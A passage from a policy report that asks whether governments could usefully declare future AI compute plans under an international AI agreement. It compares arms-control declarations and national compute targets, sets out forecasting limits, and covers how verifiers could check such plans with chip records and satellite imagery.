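| Chemical forecasts (Schedule 2) | About 14 months | Yes, down to the building | Yes, 5 days before extra activity | OPCW, at larger users and producers | Mostly on time; accuracy not public |
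| Vienna Document, weapon deployments | 1 year | Units, where possible | In the next exchange | Limited visits | Useful until Russia withdrew cooperation |
| Vienna Document, defence planning | Up to 5 years | No | In the next exchange | None | Questions only |
| London Naval Treaty | About a year | Individual ships | Yes, each January | None | False tonnages; Japan stayed outside |

Shorter plans were not consistently easier to check. Iran's plan was the longest and one of the easiest to check, while inspectors could do almost nothing with a five-year defence plan. Iran's plan set a limit for every period, starting with the first day, so the IAEA could check whether Iran was following it without waiting until year 13. A shorter horizon probably makes a forecast more accurate, since a chemical company knows more about next spring than a government knows about the next decade. But an accurate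 forecast may be too general to check, and inspectors can still check a specific forecast that turns out to be wrong.

Inspectors could use a plan when it named the sites to visit and specified what to count there. The London treaty named individual ships, but Germany still misreported *Bismarck*'s weight by several thousand tons. Britain had the ship's name and declared weight, but no inspector who could board it to take measurements and check the armour.

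The duty to report changes also helps by removing an excuse. If a chemical plant makes 70 tonnes after forecasting 40, its government cannot just say that the company changed its mind in June, because it should have declared the change before the extra production began. Iran's plan removed the same excuse without updates, because its text was fixed. The ten-year plan clause still allows the excuse, because a state need not report a change until its next annual update.

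The clearest difference between the checkable declarations and the others is whether someone could visit and measure the declared thing in the declared unit. The Vienna Document comes closest to a fair test, because the same governments send both kinds of plan. Foreign officers can count the tanks at a brigade and notice if a deployment plan was wrong, but they cannot check an intention to modernise the army this way.

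Five declarations are a small sample, and Iran's is a special case. Iran was in a weak position and accepted daily inspections to escape sanctions. Few governments would do the same for a plan they were free to keep vague. The chemical forecasts are better evidence of what ordinary states will agree to. China and the United States both met the deadline for 2026. Each has therefore accepted yearly forecasts for named plants, followed by inspections, in an industry where private companies make many of the decisions.

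## What have governments said about future compute, and how well have such plans held?

Britain, the European Union, China, India and the United Arab Emirates have all published targets for the AI compute they expect to have within a few years. In the United States, companies make most of the announcements. These plans show what states could already declare, and some are old enough to compare with what happened.

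The IAEA asks for the intended results, schedule and locations of a ten-year nuclear plan. A verifier of a compute plan would also want to know who will own the chips and whether the authorities have approved the plan.

### Britain's exaFLOPS and gigawatts

In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The government committed over £1 billion to this expansion and up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which should come online in early 2027.

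The roadmap does not define an "AI exaFLOPS". Nearly all of the 21 must come from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H200. Together, these chips reach about 21.6 exaFLOPS at the rate Nvidia advertises for 8-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros, but only 5.4 for 16-bit numbers without the shortcut. By that stricter measure, the 2030 target is about 105 exaFLOPS, or roughly 106,000 H200s.

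The roadmap expects public systems to hold only a small share of Britain's compute, and it is less definite about the rest. It forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its total data-centre capacity in 2025, but nobody has committed to building that much. The closest thing to a building plan is the AI Growth Zones programme, through which the government helps private developers get sites and power. The government wants each main zone to serve at least 500 megawatts of demand by 2030, and one to exceed a gigawatt. A single 500-megawatt zone full of H200s would have about three times the compute of the whole public target.

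The roadmap promised zones in Scotland and Wales but did not name the sites. The government has since named several sites, including one in north-east England. Britain changed government in 2026, and the new government could revise any of these targets.

### Europe's competition for gigafactories

The EU plans to subsidise "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. Governments will provide up to €10 billion and expect private investors to add at least €20 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The EU invited consortia to bid by 12 November 2026 and expects to choose the winners by early 2027. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that selected sites should start operating within 18 months after their contracts are signed.

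Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* reports that the EU can give up to four projects €500 million each over two phases, and up to three larger projects €1 billion each. Participating member states must match this funding, which totals up to €5 billion.

The EU sets the required number of chips relative to its "AI factories", the 19 publicly supported AI supercomputing centres in Europe. Each of the four smaller gigafactory projects must start with at least as many of the most advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factory has now, and then triple that number. When the European Commission first announced the gigafactories in February 2025, it spoke of about 100,000 chips in each, around four times as many as in the AI factories it was then setting up. On that scale, a smaller gigafactory would start with about 25,000 chips and end with 75,000. The Council of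 the EU (2025) also used a multiple, at least three to four times the number in the most powerful AI factories.

The EU aims to triple the capacity of data centres in general "within the next 5 to 7 years", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Commission used almost the same phrase in April 2025. Counted from then, the deadline falls between 2030 and 2032, but repeating the phrase a year later pushes the deadline back a year.

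### China's national total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants the country's "intelligent computing power", the Chinese term for AI compute, to grow from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. It set this target in its 2026–2030 plan for the information and communications industry, which became public in September 2026. The ministry calls for clusters of 10,000 accelerators and of 100,000 or more, but does not say how many clusters, where they will be or who will own them. New large facilities should have a power usage effectiveness below 1.2. The ministry promises to monitor progress and evaluate the plan halfway through.

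The plan does not state the number format, but its figure for 2025 matches the 1.59 million petaFLOPS (1,590 exaFLOPS) that China's National Data Administration reported for the same date and labelled as 16-bit. If the 2030 target uses the same format, it equals the computing power of about 9.9 million H200s.

Comparisons between countries depend on the number format. China's 9,800 looks about 23 times as large as Britain's 420, but it is about 93 times as large when both are expressed in the same 16-bit unit. Even that comparison understates Britain's total, because the British figure covers only public research computers while the Chinese one covers the whole country.

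The Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) puts the plan's expected investment at 3.8 trillion yuan over five years. That sum covers information infrastructure in general, including mobile networks, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips.

### India, the Emirates and the United States

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Its compute target was more than 10,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that most developers use as AI accelerators. Private companies own the chips, and the government subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent them.

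In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The campus needs American export licences for its chips, so the US government can delay or stop the plan.

The US government has no national target for compute. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for faster permits and more electricity but gives no quantity. The best-known American plan is Stargate, a private programme to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025. They later gave its size as 10 gigawatts, and by September 2025 they had named sites in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio.

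| Plan | Quantity and unit | Date | Location | Owner | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Research Resource | 420 AI exaFLOPS, format not given | 2030 | Not given for new systems | State, perhaps with private partners | Funding committed |
| UK, AI Growth Zones | At least 500 MW each, one above 1 GW | 2030 | Open in the roadmap, some named later | Private developers | Government goal |
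| EU, gigafactories | Up to seven, chips as a multiple of an existing site | 18 months after contracts | Depends on the winners | Consortia | Awards due by early 2027 |
| EU, all data centres | Three times present capacity | "5 to 7 years" | Not given | Not given | Political aim |
| China | 9,800 EFLOPS, format not given | 2030 | Not given | Not given | Ministry plan |
| India | More than 10,000 GPUs, models not given | Within five years of 2024 | Not given | Private providers | Cabinet decision |
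| UAE | 5 GW, including 1 GW for OpenAI | 200 MW in 2026, no date for the rest | Abu Dhabi | G42 and partners | Announced with the US |
| US, Stargate | 10 GW | Early 2029 | Several named sites | Companies | Company decision |

Almost every plan gives a quantity and some kind of date. Most leave out locations, which only the two Stargate programmes give in any detail. The plans with the most formal state approval give the least information about location. India's cabinet and China's ministry would both count as appropriate authorities, yet neither plan specifies where the chips will go. Stargate's sites in Texas are easy to locate, but the US government could argue that it never approved Stargate as a national plan and so had nothing to declare.

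### A cancelled supercomputer and other delays

The Edinburgh supercomputer is the clearest case of a compute plan that a government cancelled and then restored. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for Britain's first exascale computer, a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Installation was to begin in 2025. Labour won the election of July 2024 and dropped the £800 million project the next month, saying its predecessors had never budgeted for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it.

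In June 2025 the Labour government revived the project, with up to £750 million for UKRI, Britain's public research funding agency, to invest in it. techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, cited the episode as an example of inconsistent policy. If the new machine opens in early 2027, the cancellation will have delayed the project by roughly two years.

If Britain had declared its compute plans on the Additional Protocol's timetable, with an update each May for the previous calendar year, it would have declared the supercomputer in May 2024. In May 2025 it would have reported the August 2024 cancellation, about four weeks before the government revived the project. The verifier would have learned of the revival in May 2026. All three declarations would have been truthful, but the verifier would have been wrong about the project's status for more than half of the time between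 August 2024 and May 2026.

The EU's gigafactories are late but have not been cancelled. The European Commission planned to open the competition in the first quarter of 2026 but opened it at the end of July, about four months after that quarter ended. Such a delay matters more than it would for a reactor because the performance of leading systems has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continues, they will become about 36 per cent more powerful during a four-month delay.

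Companies also announce capacity before they have it. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre that his company xAI was building in Memphis, was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. The research group Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site's cooling equipment could support only about 350 megawatts at that point. The site continued to grow during the year, so the shortfall was a delay. Musk may also have meant the power that the finished cluster would use. A declaration form would have to list planned, installed and operating power separately, or a company could enter any of the three.

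Installed capacity may also sit unused. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese computing facilities had a rack utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent in mid-2026. A country can therefore meet a target for installed capacity on time while more than a quarter of its rack space is unused.

### China's 2025 target and a change of unit

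In the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), MIIT and five other Chinese agencies set targets for total computing power of 220 EFLOPS in 2023, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025. The share of AI compute was to rise from 25 per cent to 30 and then 35 per cent over the same years. Multiplying the two gives an AI target of 78 EFLOPS for 2024 and 105 for 2025.

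The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites ministry figures of 280 EFLOPS in total and 90 for AI at the end of 2024. On these figures, China beat its 2024 targets by 8 per cent overall and 15 per cent for AI.

For the first quarter of 2025, the Digital China Summit (2025) gives 748 EFLOPS of AI compute, more than eight times the figure for the previous December. China can hardly have increased its AI compute that much in three months, so officials had almost certainly started to count in a different unit.

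China's compute figures probably switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers between the 2023 plan and June 2025. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS as 16-bit. The 2023 plan does not name its format, but its glossary equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. A Tianhe-2A had a theoretical peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS on 64-bit numbers and about twice that on 32-bit numbers, so five of them make one EFLOPS only in 32-bit terms. The format greatly affects the rated speed of AI chips, which are built for short numbers. Nvidia rates the H200 at 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate.

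By the end of 2025 China reported 1,590 EFLOPS, about fifteen times the target of 105, but the two figures use different units. If the change of unit explains the whole jump from 90 to 748, one old EFLOPS equals about 8.3 new ones, and 1,590 becomes roughly 191 in the old unit, or 82 per cent above the target. China must also have installed some chips during the three months of that jump, so the true conversion factor is probably lower and the overshoot larger. But the factor also depends on the mix of chips, which changed during 2025, so the estimate could be well off in either direction.

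Even before this change, Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, could not reconcile China's reported total of 197 EFLOPS with the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which together reached only 5.24 EFLOPS. The two figures measure different things. The list ranks individual machines by their measured performance on a 64-bit test, while the ministry adds up the capacity of ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers across the country.

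A verifier could easily have accounted for the change if China had published one year's total in both units. Without that overlap, a government could hide a shortfall by changing units, and even an honest change looks like an enormous violation to anyone who compares the numbers without their units.

### Targets that were too low

Most national nuclear targets for 2020 were too high, while several compute targets have been too low. India planned for more than 10,000 GPUs and had about 38,000 by the end of 2025, partly because the total includes chips that companies have agreed to rent out under India's scheme, whether or not they bought them for it. The total also counts older and cheaper accelerators the same as the best ones, so India has probably not obtained four times the compute it planned.

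China may beat its new target early too. Its AI compute has to grow by about 44 per cent a year to go from 1,590 EFLOPS to 9,800 in five years. By the end of June 2026 it had reached 2,185 EFLOPS, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua (2026). That increase is consistent with the 788 EFLOPS that a vice-minister gave for June 2025 in a speech reported in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Growth slowed to 37 per cent over the first half of 2026, but at that six-month pace China would still pass 9,800 EFLOPS in late 2028.

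The ministry may expect a slowdown, for example because Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips. It may also have chosen a target it was sure to reach, as officials have good reason to do when their superiors will evaluate the plan. For a verifier, a target that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because a shortfall in reactors or chips seldom threatens anyone, while a state with twice its declared compute has capacity that other governments did not expect.

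Companies' spending plans have also been too low. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned at the start of 2025 to spend about $75 billion that year on capital investment, mostly servers and data centres. It raised the figure to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October, and spent about $91 billion, 22 per cent above the original plan. Meta planned to spend $60–65 billion and spent about $72 billion. In February 2026 Alphabet said it would spend $175–185 billion that year, about double the 2025 total.

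These companies know their own orders better than any government does and answer to investors for what they announce, yet they could not predict twelve months of spending to within 10 per cent. Spending is also a poor measure of compute, because higher chip and memory prices raise it even if a company buys no more of either.

### How far ahead can anyone plan compute?

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. If either stopped growing, because of a shortage of electricity for instance, overall growth would fall to about 1.6-fold a year.

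A planner who does not know which rate will apply gets the following forecasts, starting from 1 today.

| Years ahead | At 1.6-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year | Higher forecast divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 98 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 110 | 9,537 | 87 |

The same calculation gives the longest useful horizon for any required accuracy. The gap between the forecasts grows by a factor of 2.5/1.6, or 1.5625, each year, so if a verifier can accept a gap of up to a factor of k, the horizon is ln k / ln 1.5625 years. That is about 1.6 years for a factor of two. A tenfold gap would make the forecast useless for most purposes, and even accepting that extends the horizon to just over five years.

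Nuclear capacity changes much more slowly than compute. If an analyst cannot tell whether a country's reactor fleet will grow by 3 or 8 per cent a year, the higher forecast takes almost fifteen years to reach twice the lower one. A ten-year horizon can therefore suit a nuclear programme, while the same accuracy for compute would require a horizon of less than two years.

The rates from Pilz and colleagues describe the leading machines, not national totals, which could grow faster or slower. But forecasts of national totals have done no better. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC predicted that China would have 1,037 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. Tao was still quoting the 2025 figure seven weeks before the end of that year. The official total for the end of 2025 was 53 per cent higher, and by June 2026 China had reached 79 per cent of IDC's figure for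 2028. IDC may define AI compute more narrowly than the Chinese government does, which would explain part of the difference.

A growth rate is also a crude basis for a plan. A government that lists its projects can plan more accurately for the first few years, because it knows which buildings are under construction and which machines it has paid for. Most of the uncertainty comes from projects that nobody has proposed yet. The longer projects take to build, the further ahead a list of them can reach.

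### Reactors take longer to build than data centres

A power reactor usually takes five to ten years to build, and often longer in Europe. The first reactor in the United Arab Emirates took eight years from the start of construction in 2012 to grid connection in 2020. Planning and licensing add several more years. Most of the reactors that will be operating in five years are therefore already running or under construction, so a list of current projects is a fairly complete forecast.

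Large data centres usually take one to three years to build, but the fastest builders need much less. In 2024, xAI set up its first cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, partly because it used an empty factory. It then doubled the number of chips in about three months.

At that speed, a cluster could be running before its declaration was due on the Additional Protocol's timetable. A government that approved a similar cluster at the start of January would not have to declare it for more than sixteen months, and by then it would have been operating for a year. Few projects move so quickly, but a verifier would worry most about a state that was rushing to build.

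### Land, grid connections and power

Some parts of a data centre take much longer to arrange than others, so a state can foresee the slower ones further in advance. The approximate times below apply to large sites in countries with busy electricity grids.

| Item | How far ahead builders commit to it |
|---|---|
| Land and planning permission | Several years, and the site lasts for decades |
| Grid connection | Three to ten years |
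| Large gas turbines and transformers | Two to seven years |
| Building and cooling | One to three years |
| Number and model of chips | Months to about two years |

A company that wants a gigawatt data center in 2031 probably has to choose the site and apply for electricity now, but it can choose the chips later. Nvidia brings out a new generation about once a year, so a buyer that ordered in 2026 for 2031 would receive obsolete hardware. New chips can also require different wiring and cooling. Nvidia's main rack design of 2024 draws about 120 kilowatts, and the company has announced one for 2027 that draws about 600. A state could therefore declare the site and its maximum power five years ahead and declare the chips when the operator orders them.

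Requests for power are much less reliable than signed contracts, because developers often apply for connections in several places and build in one. By late 2025 the operator of the main Texas grid had received requests from large new users, mostly data centres, for more than 200 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. If the United States had declared all these requests as planned capacity, it would have overstated its future compute several times over. Paid deposits and orders for transformers would be better evidence that a developer means to build.

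Grid records can also miss a data centre that generates its own electricity. xAI ran part of its first Memphis cluster on gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. A declaration limited to grid connections would omit such sites, although the turbines, fuel and permits they need leave other records.

Even an accurate power figure only limits how much compute a site can have. A one-gigawatt site full of H200s has about 650 EFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues found that the power demand of leading systems doubled each year while their performance grew 2.5-fold, so compute per watt rose about 25 per cent a year. If this continues and the owner replaces all the chips after five years, the site will have about 2,000 EFLOPS, three times as much as before, and the state's declaration of one gigawatt will still be correct.

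## What would a declared compute plan tell a verifier?

A compute plan would help a verifier only if it added something to other declarations, trade records and satellite images. Since 2023, researchers have published detailed proposals for checking compliance with an international AI agreement. Under these proposals, governments or companies would declare a great deal about the chips they have and how they use them, but hardly anything about what they intend to build.

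### What existing proposals ask states to declare

Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is one of the earliest detailed proposals for verifying compliance with rules on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model in training, and developers would keep a record of how they trained it. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the saved copies matched the record. The verifier would also have to track chips from the factory to know which ones to sample.

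In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker imagined a treaty that would require each state to report the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its most advanced AI chips to an international organisation, and to update the report regularly. The report would also cover the machines that make the chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues described how inspectors could visit a data centre and compare the identifiers on its chips with such an inventory. This resembles the accounting that states do for uranium, which covers stocks and movements.

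*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) asks organisations with thousands of AI chips to declare the large clusters they own and what they use large clusters for. The verifier must then confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that nobody is using compute without declaring it. The paper proposes six largely independent methods for this: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and open sources as useful supplements.

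*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most demanding text, a draft treaty for the United States and China that other countries could join. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. (The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200 but less memory, and researchers often express other chips' capacity in "H100-equivalents".) Each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them, and would update it at least every 90 days.

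MIRI's draft requires advance notice of two things. A state must give at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, and must report any training run above 10^22 operations before the run begins, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes how the two countries could work up to such a treaty, at an early stage by periodically disclosing the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems and notifying each other of major training runs in advance. These notices would help a verifier prepare for the next few weeks or months, but not for a data centre that opens in three years.

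*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including those of Wasil, Baker and Scher and their colleagues. Another of the eight, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), considers five families of possible agreements, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, five include reports on how compute is used, and four require an authority's approval before training. None of the comparison's categories covers planned construction, but Koopmanschap and Barten grouped many specific measures under broad headings, so one of those headings could include a minor clause about future sites.

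No published proposal appears to discuss a ten-year compute plan, or even a five-year one. This is probably because most proposals aim to control how developers use chips, and inspectors can check that only once the chips exist. MIRI's draft would also place chip factories under international monitoring, so the treaty's technical body would know about every new chip even if countries declared no plans. The case for compute plans therefore rests mostly on comparison with other agreements and on reasoning about how a verifier would use them.

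### Chips with nowhere to go

A verifier could check whether a country's activities are consistent with its compute plan, as inspectors can with a ten-year nuclear plan when a country makes centrifuge parts but its plan includes no uranium enrichment. The country and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

The country declares data centres with a total capacity of 1,500 megawatts and a plan to reach 2,000 megawatts by the end of 2029. Each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, cooling and everything else in the building. The existing sites can therefore power 750,000 accelerators, and the sites in the plan will bring the total to one million. Sales and customs records show that suppliers have already delivered 1.3 million.

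If the country had declared only its existing sites, the verifier would see 550,000 more accelerators than those sites could take. The government could reply that the extra accelerators were waiting for new buildings, and the verifier would have no way to dispute this. With the plan, the verifier knows the new buildings can take 250,000 at most. The other 300,000 would need 600 megawatts that the country neither has nor plans to build.

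There are several innocent explanations:

- Operators have scrapped older accelerators that still count in the delivery records.
- Some of the accelerators are spares, or a company bought them early for a data centre due after 2029.
- A distributor has sold them on to another country.
- Companies are building data centres that no government body has approved, so the plan does not include them.
- Universities and small firms have installed them in clusters too small to declare.

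The suspicious explanations are that the country has a secret data centre, that an operator has put more accelerators in a declared building than it admits, or that someone is smuggling them to a country under export controls. The verifier could ask for scrapping certificates, visit the distributor's warehouse and compare its sales with the other country's import records. If these checks accounted for 280,000 of the accelerators, the remaining 20,000 would still be enough for a substantial cluster, but the verifier would have far fewer to trace.

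The verifier should check the figure of 2 kilowatts before asking any of these questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group converts between chips and power. The group adds 14 per cent to the power of the AI servers for other computing equipment. It then normally adds 20 per cent for cooling and electrical losses at sites run by the largest cloud companies, and 40 per cent elsewhere. The table applies these factors to the H200, whose server draws up to 1.275 kilowatts per chip.

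| What the estimate includes | Power per H200 | H200s in 2,000 MW | Unexplained, out of 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, plus 20% for cooling and losses | 1.53 kW | 1,307,000 | None |
| Server and other equipment, plus 20% | 1.74 kW | 1,147,000 | 153,000 |
| The example's round figure | 2.00 kW | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Server and other equipment, plus 40% | 2.03 kW | 983,000 | 317,000 |

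The first estimate is not absurd, and it removes the whole discrepancy. A government accused of hiding 300,000 accelerators could answer that its data centres were efficient. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to convert power into a number of chips, or the state would have to declare the number and model of its chips as well as the power.

Delivery records also have errors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, with no owner named, and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace many of these chips but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If even a third of those were in one country, they would outnumber the 300,000 chips in the example.

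### What outsiders can already see

One objection to declared compute plans is that large data centres are hard to hide. Anyone can buy satellite images, and many local governments publish building permits. Epoch AI's public database is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from such sources. It began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. A year later it covered 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment and a facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts.

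The researchers usually start with a news report or company announcement. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They look for backup generators, an electrical substation and above all cooling equipment, because the amount of heat a building can remove shows roughly how much power its computers use.

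At a Google building in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and measured the fans at 5.5 metres across. From this they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water given in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI says that 80 per cent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If an observer estimates one site at 2,000 megawatts, the true figure could easily be 2,600, so the 600 missing megawatts in the example would be within the margin of error. Across many sites, independent errors would partly cancel out, but an error shared by all the estimates, such as a wrong assumption about a type of cooling, would not. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 megawatts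 for a single building, which it recognised as unrealistic.

The database covers an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the figure as 44 per cent from 86 sites in September 2026, so adding ten sites raised it by only one percentage point. Some of the missing compute is in places without news coverage or online permits, and some is in data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of chips. A standard Amazon building can contain tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

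The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a commercial rival, sells its model to companies. A government with its own satellites and spies can surely do better than either, but it may be unwilling to show its evidence to an international body. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute.

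Outsiders also find it hard to see who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret. A compute plan that named the intended users would give a verifier information that satellite images can't, though the users might change before the building opened.

Outside observers know less about future data centres than about existing ones. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only after construction has started, which in practice limits most of its forecasts to two or three years. Permits can show more, but companies change their plans. For instance, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

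A declared plan that covered individual sites could tell a verifier whether the authorities had approved an expansion, and for what date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and will have 351 by early 2028. One report suggests that the site could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed this second phase. Outsiders cannot tell from the site's current appearance whether the Chinese authorities have approved it, and a declared national total for 2030 would not show this either.

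The same site shows why the verifier would also want to know the chip type. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis, has about 1.1 million and 946 megawatts, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An observer who assumed the Huawei buildings held American chips would overestimate their compute by a factor of two and a half.

Smaller sites are harder to see, even if a state does not try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. This limit comes from one study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all those below it. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital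 or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a state tries to hide its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also suggest searching electricity grids for unusual loads, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But they point out that a state could generate that much power covertly, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers are large enough.

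A declared plan could help a verifier interpret satellite images, even though a state hiding a data centre would leave it out of the plan. Today, finding an unfamiliar data centre is no evidence of wrongdoing, because nobody had to announce it. If the state had promised to declare every site above 10 megawatts before construction, building an undeclared site of that size would itself be a breach, and the verifier would not have to show what the chips were for. The rule on early design information had the same effect at Fordow.

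Outside observers can also test whether the declared list is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers find 40 large sites in a country without seeing its declaration, and 38 of them are on the list. The government has declared 95 per cent of the sites that outsiders could find. The true percentage is probably lower, since any site the government wanted to hide would be harder for observers to find. A verifier would ask about the two missing sites first.

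### Time to prepare monitoring and hire inspectors

If the verifier learned about a data centre before construction, the builders could make room for monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that engineers could add some sensors and network devices to existing clusters, but the strongest versions of the network devices would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. The sensor-based method would probably also need a small, physically secure computer cluster, trusted by both sides, to check the results by repeating parts of the declared work. At the design stage, a builder can easily reserve a room for this cluster, or route the network cables through a few points where inspectors can attach their devices. Moving the cables in a working data centre would mean switching off expensive machines.

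A declared plan could also help a verifier spot problems with a site before construction. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in the same facility. A government could adjust a planned campus to meet both conditions, whereas a completed one might have to close or move its chips. Early visits would also let inspectors see cable ducts and underground rooms before builders covered them.

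This argument supports early notice more than it supports a long plan. Even notice given when construction begins would usually leave the verifier enough time to install cameras and meters. A five-year plan would be more useful to manufacturers of monitoring devices, who would want to know whether the verifier needed equipment for 30 sites or 300. Many of these devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing them among the remaining tasks.

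The verifier would also need to know how many inspectors to hire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could begin physical inspections with existing methods, but that these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until better technology can replace some of their work.

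A rough calculation shows how many inspectors this could require. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If the United States and China each kept one inspector at every site, together they would need about ten people per site. A country that planned 2,000 megawatts on two large campuses would therefore require about 20 inspectors, while the same capacity divided among forty 50-megawatt sites would require about 400.

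The inspection effort would depend mainly on how many separate places inspectors had to watch, unlike at nuclear plants, where throughput matters. A plan that gave only the total in megawatts would therefore be nearly useless for staffing. A state could give the number of places without revealing any addresses. An inaccurate plan would do less harm in staffing than in a consistency check, since at worst there would be a few dozen inspectors too many or too few.

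### Could a cheat file a plausible plan?

A government with a secret AI programme would leave the programme's site out of its compute plan, and could otherwise copy the style and level of detail of an honest plan. Whether the verifier could still learn anything from the plan depends on how hard it would be for that government to carry out the declared part.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a hidden programme (the numbers in this example are invented). The state then declares that it will "expand national AI capacity in line with demand". If honest states and cheats are equally likely to write this, the probability stays at 10 per cent. The verifier would also learn little by checking later whether the state kept to its plan, because almost any outcome would fit it.

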